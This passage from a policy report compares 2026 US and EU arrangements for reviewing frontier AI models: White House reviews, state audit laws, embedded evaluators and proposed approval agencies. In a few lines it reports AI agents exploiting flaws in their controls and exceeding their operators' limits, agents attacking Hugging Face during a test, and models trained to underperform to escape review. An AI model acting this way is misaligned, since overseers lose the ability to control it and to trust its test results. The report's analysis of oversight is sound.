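The reviewers have little protection from the president. The order requires the departments to consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director, and the GPT-5.6 request came from two White House offices. A president can also cancel an executive order at will, as Trump did with his predecessor's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025. Galileo's accreditation board, by contrast, has its independence written into law.

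Pressure from the White House could make reviewers either more lenient or stricter. Trump nearly abandoned the order because it might slow American companies down, and a reviewer who knew this might hesitate to report a problem. Yet within weeks, the administration had restricted two leading models. Developers therefore have to guess which concern will prevail when their models are ready, and reviewers may have to guess too.

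Published test results would help outsiders see whether officials had followed the evidence. But De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

### Reviewers who want to use the models

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which wants these models for its own work. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA's director therefore judges how dangerous a model is while working for a department that has been told to adopt it.

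An agency that is eager to use a model may play down its faults in the review, like the commanders who approved their own systems under the Pentagon's older rules. It may also exaggerate the danger of a public release, because a model that finds unknown flaws is more useful to spies if nobody else has it. The NSA faced a similar conflict of interest when it evaluated commercial products in the 1980s.

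Shortly before the Mythos preview, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, one of the companies under review, a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and Tom's Hardware described the case as unresolved in early June. The order therefore asked Anthropic to give its most sensitive models to an agency of the department it was suing. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

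The public evidence does not show that the dispute influenced the Fable decision. The letter came from the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. The government also restricted OpenAI, which was not in a similar dispute. But the letter gave no reasons, so an official who wanted to punish Anthropic could have sent the same one. A reviewer from outside the Pentagon would remove some of the suspicion, as would a rule that the NSA must step aside when its parent department is in a lawsuit with the developer.

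### The secret framework and the charge of an unwritten licence

A White House official said on 3 August that the AI framework was finished, and companies were due to discuss it at the White House the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

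There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the NSA's role but accepts that publishing the tests could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its model to do badly on them to escape the review. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory reviews, argues that private testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

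These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the rules of the procedure. According to tportal, an official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. Some of the secrecy was therefore a choice unrelated to protecting classified tests.

De Mooy considers pre-release review reasonable in principle and compares it with older export controls. For decades, the government published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of cyber capability that make a model subject to review, as well as a threshold for the computing used in training. Earlier American proposals used 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵.

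One advantage of a computing limit is that developers know in advance whether a model will exceed it. But a more efficient method can produce a dangerous model below the limit, and later training can add abilities with little extra computing. The limit would work as a first screen before the classified test.

De Mooy also lists gaps in the procedure. Nobody outside the process knows when the thirty days start, whether officials can extend them or what happens when they run out. Developers have no known way to appeal. Around 100 organisations had early access in August, without any published criteria for choosing them. Early access is valuable because, for example, a bank that has it can repair its systems before its competitors can.

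Critics concluded that the voluntary review was in effect an unwritten licensing requirement. *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026) described the GPT-5.6 restrictions with the words "So much for voluntary review." In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the framework was truly voluntary.

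The charge fits June 2026 well, when two leading developers could not sell their newest models freely until officials were satisfied. An ordinary licensing law would also have burdened them, but it would normally have included a stated standard, a deadline for officials and a right of appeal. The charge is harder to assess for the months after August, because companies may have joined the framework willingly and the government may have asked them for very little.

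### From September to early December

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review before releasing it in September. The public knows this because Altman chose to mention it, calling the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say that a review took place. On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had written to the White House asking it to release the framework.

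On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls, as OpenAI had learned that summer. They also recommend a risk assessment before each training run or test, with work starting only when "leadership is satisfied", according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). This refers to the developer's own leadership, so the approval stays inside the company.

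The review was still voluntary in mid-November. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make it compulsory, but the bill had only reached committee.

On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about discoveries by AI companies that affect some of the encryption now in use. The agencies had examined the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The statement did not name the affected systems. The agencies could handle a model review the same way, publishing the conclusion and withholding the dangerous details.

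Two days later the Financial Times reported doubts about how well the developers could protect their models from state-backed hackers. Its sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a widely used security scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but Reuters could not verify the report. If hackers steal a model's weights during development, a review before release comes too late. On the same day Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, where they could check both the security and the model.

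## Proposals for independent approval of advanced AI

Most proposals for outside checks on advanced AI would make testing more independent but still let the developer decide whether to release the model. A few would let a public body stop a release. The European Union will require some AI products to have an outside body's certificate before release, but that rule does not cover general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra.

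### What nine other industries do

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked which audits of advanced AI a government should carry out itself. They studied nine existing inspection systems, eight American and one European. Three deal with computer security at nuclear power plants, defence contractors and electricity grids. The other six cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities and large online platforms.

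They divide an audit into devising the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved throughout. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges the firms. From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is more critical if a failure would badly hurt outsiders, if nobody understands the risks well, if the company's claims are hard to verify, or if the audit produces sensitive information. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one.
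2. If the audit is less critical, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them. A large number of audits favours private firms, since no agency could examine every radio.
3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

One proposal would involve public bodies directly in testing AI models for the gravest dangers, especially when testers need to examine a model's inner workings. Criminals could learn from the results how to misuse the model, so testers may need security clearances. The methods are also new and unstandardised, which makes it easy for a hired auditor to be lenient. Private firms could audit a company's management and most of its security, and run simple tests that only score a model's answers. A public body would accredit these firms and penalise bad work.

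The evidence for putting AI in the critical group is thin. It consists of ratings from one to three on up to seven factors, averaged for each industry. Nuclear security scored 2.66, aviation 2.43, electricity grids 1.86 and radio devices 1.43. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, so it could rank below electricity grids or above nuclear security. Some of the measures are also crude, such as using the length of the relevant technical standards to help represent how uncertain the risks are.

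Stein and colleagues also describe how governments arrange inspections, but don't measure how well the inspections work. Their cases show that heavy public involvement is normal in dangerous industries, which is a reason to take it seriously but doesn't prove that it makes anyone safer.

The study estimates that the United States would need hundreds of public auditors, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They would "judge" the evidence by writing an audit report, but they would not approve systems. The study does not cover what happens after the report, except to recommend that regulators connect the results to enforcement and that developers say before a test what they will do if it goes badly.

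### Auditors that the developer hires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, passed as SB 315, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500m. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. From 2028 they must also hire an auditor every year to check whether they have obeyed the act's rules on safety frameworks and reports.

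The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. An auditor could therefore find that a company had fully complied with a weak framework.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of influence, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The act doesn't limit how many years in a row a firm may audit the same company. Nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's checks either, which the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

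The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules, and the developer must publish the report within thirty days, with redactions. The attorney general can sue for up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. Since the act applies only to companies with revenue above $500m, a first fine cannot exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act does not let the auditor or the state keep a model off the market because of a bad audit.

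OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. A company that already publishes a framework may want its competitors to have to publish one too, so the companies' support doesn't prove the law is weak.

California's governor signed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency will set criteria for recognising expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these auditors to charge the company they assess a market-rate fee, but not one that depends on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest or poor work. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

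The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether an AI system has the controls that state law requires. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company within the past year.

An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill extended that ban for twelve months afterwards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Under the final text, an auditor could finish a favourable report in May and join the company in June. Outsiders would find it hard to believe that the job had no effect on the report, even if that were true.

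California's AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to list whatever the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in the evidence. This rule would have been useful in the GCC High case, where Microsoft's assessors reportedly told FedRAMP about such gaps only in private. But under AB 1405 the auditor gives the report to the company, so the public may never see the list.

Two federal efforts also rely on auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the administration's displeasure, which may be a more serious threat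 than a small fine after the events of June.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). According to De Mooy, it would require independent audits, security tests and more disclosure from developers. On 10 September, MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled.

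### Examiners inside the company

An examiner based at the company could find out about a dangerous training run while it was still going, whereas a yearly auditor would read about it months later. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators in this way, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes evaluators who have much the same access as employees to a company's systems, staff and documents. Until then, most outside tests had examined a model before release through its public or partner interface. An embedded evaluator can also check which internal systems the company lets its models control, and whether anyone responds to alerts. These checks matter because incidents can happen before there is a finished product to review, as when OpenAI's agents attacked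 Hugging Face during a test.

GovAI wants evaluators to start with three subjects: how the company monitors AI agents that work inside it, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

An escalated concern is only a warning, because the chief executive would still make the decision. Teresa Fryer's advice not to authorize HealthCare.gov was also only a warning.

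Like CAISI, the evaluators depend on the goodwill of a company that can end the arrangement. Working beside the company's engineers every day will help them understand the models, but it may lead to friendships and job offers. A law that guaranteed access would remove the threat of expulsion, but not the other pressures.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, goes further than the companies' commitments. It calls for independent examiners inside AI companies and compares them with the federal staff who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and with the inspectors the Pentagon stations in its contractors' factories while the work is going on.

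The same proposal would have the government, rather than developers, define what counts as dangerous. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would be modelled on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

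A common scale would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audits, because a company could no longer pass by following its own weak rules. It would also have helped in August, when OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical but had no written standard for a Critical model's safeguards. The proposal's six-month deadline for the agencies to publish the scale is ambitious, because a model's danger depends on what people manage to make it do, which is harder to measure than the amount of plutonium in a building.

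### A public agency that can stop a release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and can carry out classified work. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and give the department any information it requested. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1m a day.

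The bill sets a serious penalty for refusing to cooperate, but it does not make release depend on a good test result. A company that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly on the tests. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could then decide whether to require approval.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes an agency that can act on what it finds. It would normally review a model for thirty days before release, have outside experts validate the results, and publish written findings. If a credible and acute threat appeared, the agency could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. It would have another thirty days to get the evidence independently validated and write a final decision.

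The agency could match the remedy to the problem. A narrow way round a model's safeguards might need only a repair and some monitoring, while a moderate increase in what criminals could do might justify conditions on the release. In June 2026 the government's only tool was export controls, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone.

Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government, and any order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The burden of proof makes a large difference when the evidence is poor. In the earlier invented example, the highest risk worth accepting was 2%. Suppose the agency's tests can establish only that a model's risk is between 1% and 5%. An approver who needed proof that the risk was below 2% would refuse the release. Rasser's agency would have to allow it, because it could not prove that the risk was above 2%.

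Officials often do not know how serious a system's weaknesses are, as happened with HealthCare.gov and in the review of GCC High. A thirty-day limit could reward a developer for answering questions slowly, unless time the agency spent waiting for information did not count.

Rasser expects critics to say that the industry or the president would capture the agency. He replies that the existing arrangement is already open to capture, since private claims that nobody had publicly validated led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day. He would build the agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but give its leaders fixed terms, protect its budget and require written findings. Critics call CAISI too political because the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser agrees, and argues that CAISI therefore needs legal protection.

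Of the proposed safeguards for an independent AI approval agency, written findings would help most, because a court or a journalist could compare the agency's decisions with the evidence. Fixed terms may help less than hoped, because President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 before their terms ended. The agency would also see the same few companies every month and recruit from the same small group of specialists, so it could gradually adopt their view of which risks are normal.

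A clear law would also make refusals easier to defend. The export rules that the government used against Anthropic may not apply when a foreigner uses a model that stays on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order in June, arguing that the government had no legal authority for it. If judges agree, an agency without a new law could lose its power to stop a model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change to the existing federal review. Government-funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. At present, the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it.

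These centres take no money from AI developers. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. Those contracts are also a weakness, because the Pentagon wants to use the models. The agencies would still decide whether the review covers a model, but not whether the developer may release it.

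### European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has something close to accreditation, but only for some products. Under rules that do not apply yet, an AI system inside a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices, will go through that product's usual procedure. An independent certification body will examine it, and the manufacturer will not be able to sell the product without a certificate.

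Certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features may also need assessment by an outside body. The developer can assess such a system itself if it has fully applied the official technical standards. If it hasn't, or if no such standards exist, a certification body must assess the system. When the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the certification body's place. As with Australia's rule for top-secret systems, the decision moves to a public body when the risks are greater.

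For most other uses that the act calls high-risk, including AI that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for benefits, the developer checks its own compliance. If the invented benefits agency were European, the company that sold it such a system could declare that the system met the rules, and no outsider would have to agree before caseworkers began using it.

Where the act does require a certification body, the developer usually chooses and pays it. National authorities supervise these bodies and can withdraw their status. As with the Common Criteria laboratories, the arrangement depends on whether the authorities are willing to do so.

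Different rules apply to general-purpose models. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, but does not need permission to release it. The Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher.

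Rasser's agency would normally examine a model before release, whereas the Commission can wait until afterwards. Waiting avoids a queue of models awaiting review, but if a developer publishes a model's weights, an order to withdraw the model will not recover copies that others have downloaded.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Who tests | Who pays the tester | Who decides on release | After a bad result |
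|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Auditor chosen by the developer | Developer | Developer | Published report and possible fines |
| California's recognised auditors | Auditor, if the developer wants one | Usually the developer | Developer | Nothing automatic |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders admitted by the company | Depends on the agreement | Developer | Warning and report |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Government | Developer, once it has cooperated | Release remains legal |
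| Rasser's agency | Agency and outside experts | Government | Developer, unless the agency intervenes | Repairs, conditions or a temporary ban |
| EU outside certification | Certification body | Developer | Certification body | No certificate and no sale |
| EU general-purpose models | Developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Each pays for its own tests | Developer | Possible restriction, withdrawal or fine |

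Of these, only outside certification in the EU requires an outsider's approval, as an authorization to operate does when the approver is separate. Rasser's agency and the Commission could veto a model, but the model would go ahead if they did nothing. The others create audits or compulsory tests.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody expects to certify an AI model as truly safe, and that private companies know much more about the subject than the government. An approver only has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, not certify that the model is safe, but officials who can't follow the evidence will make that decision badly.

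In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend a gradual approach, which California adopted in an earlier law and Illinois built on. Under this approach, companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the knowledge, but they must disclose their evidence and let public bodies check it. Lawmakers can write stricter rules once they know more. The report's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. Of its eighteen writers and advisers, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to a Californian state agency.

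Private auditors can hire more easily than a government, but they lack agreed standards. The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" for this reason, according to Citizen Portal, while a supporter compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses rely on. The Chamber's objection is reasonable, since accountants have detailed rules to check a company against. But Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and waiting for perfect standards would prolong that problem.

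**Speed.** OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to declaring the safeguards sufficient. A yearly audit could fall many months before or after such a decision, while an embedded evaluator could observe it as it was made. Rasser's thirty-day review would have delayed Astra slightly if it had begun with the warning, and by a month if it had begun when the safeguards were ready. He wants fixed deadlines partly because he worries that sudden bans will drive customers to Chinese models. Approving every training run would be much slower than any of these arrangements, and none of the proposals clearly requires it.

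Illinois developers can redact trade secrets and security details from both the published audit and the copy they give the state. They must describe what they removed and why, if they can do so safely. Embedded evaluators will see more, but the companies may want to control what the evaluators publish. The agency Rasser proposes would write both public and classified assessments. That seems better than the current federal review, which doesn't require anyone to publish a result.

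OpenAI has accepted part of the case for outside checks. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, supports stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release. Such an evaluation would not require OpenAI to wait for permission before releasing a model.

An approval can protect a company from liability. The first version of SB 813 would have given developers immunity from lawsuits over harm from models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Developers would have had a strong reason to find the most lenient certifier, and the people harmed would have lost their chance of compensation.

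By mid-2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no commission and no immunity. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a court can consider that a company passed an audit and still find it responsible.

This is a sensible compromise as long as the injured person can see what the auditor checked. Bank customers who disputed withdrawals often could not. The November framework raises the related problem that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons may shield companies that make military AI from liability, even for risks they should have foreseen.
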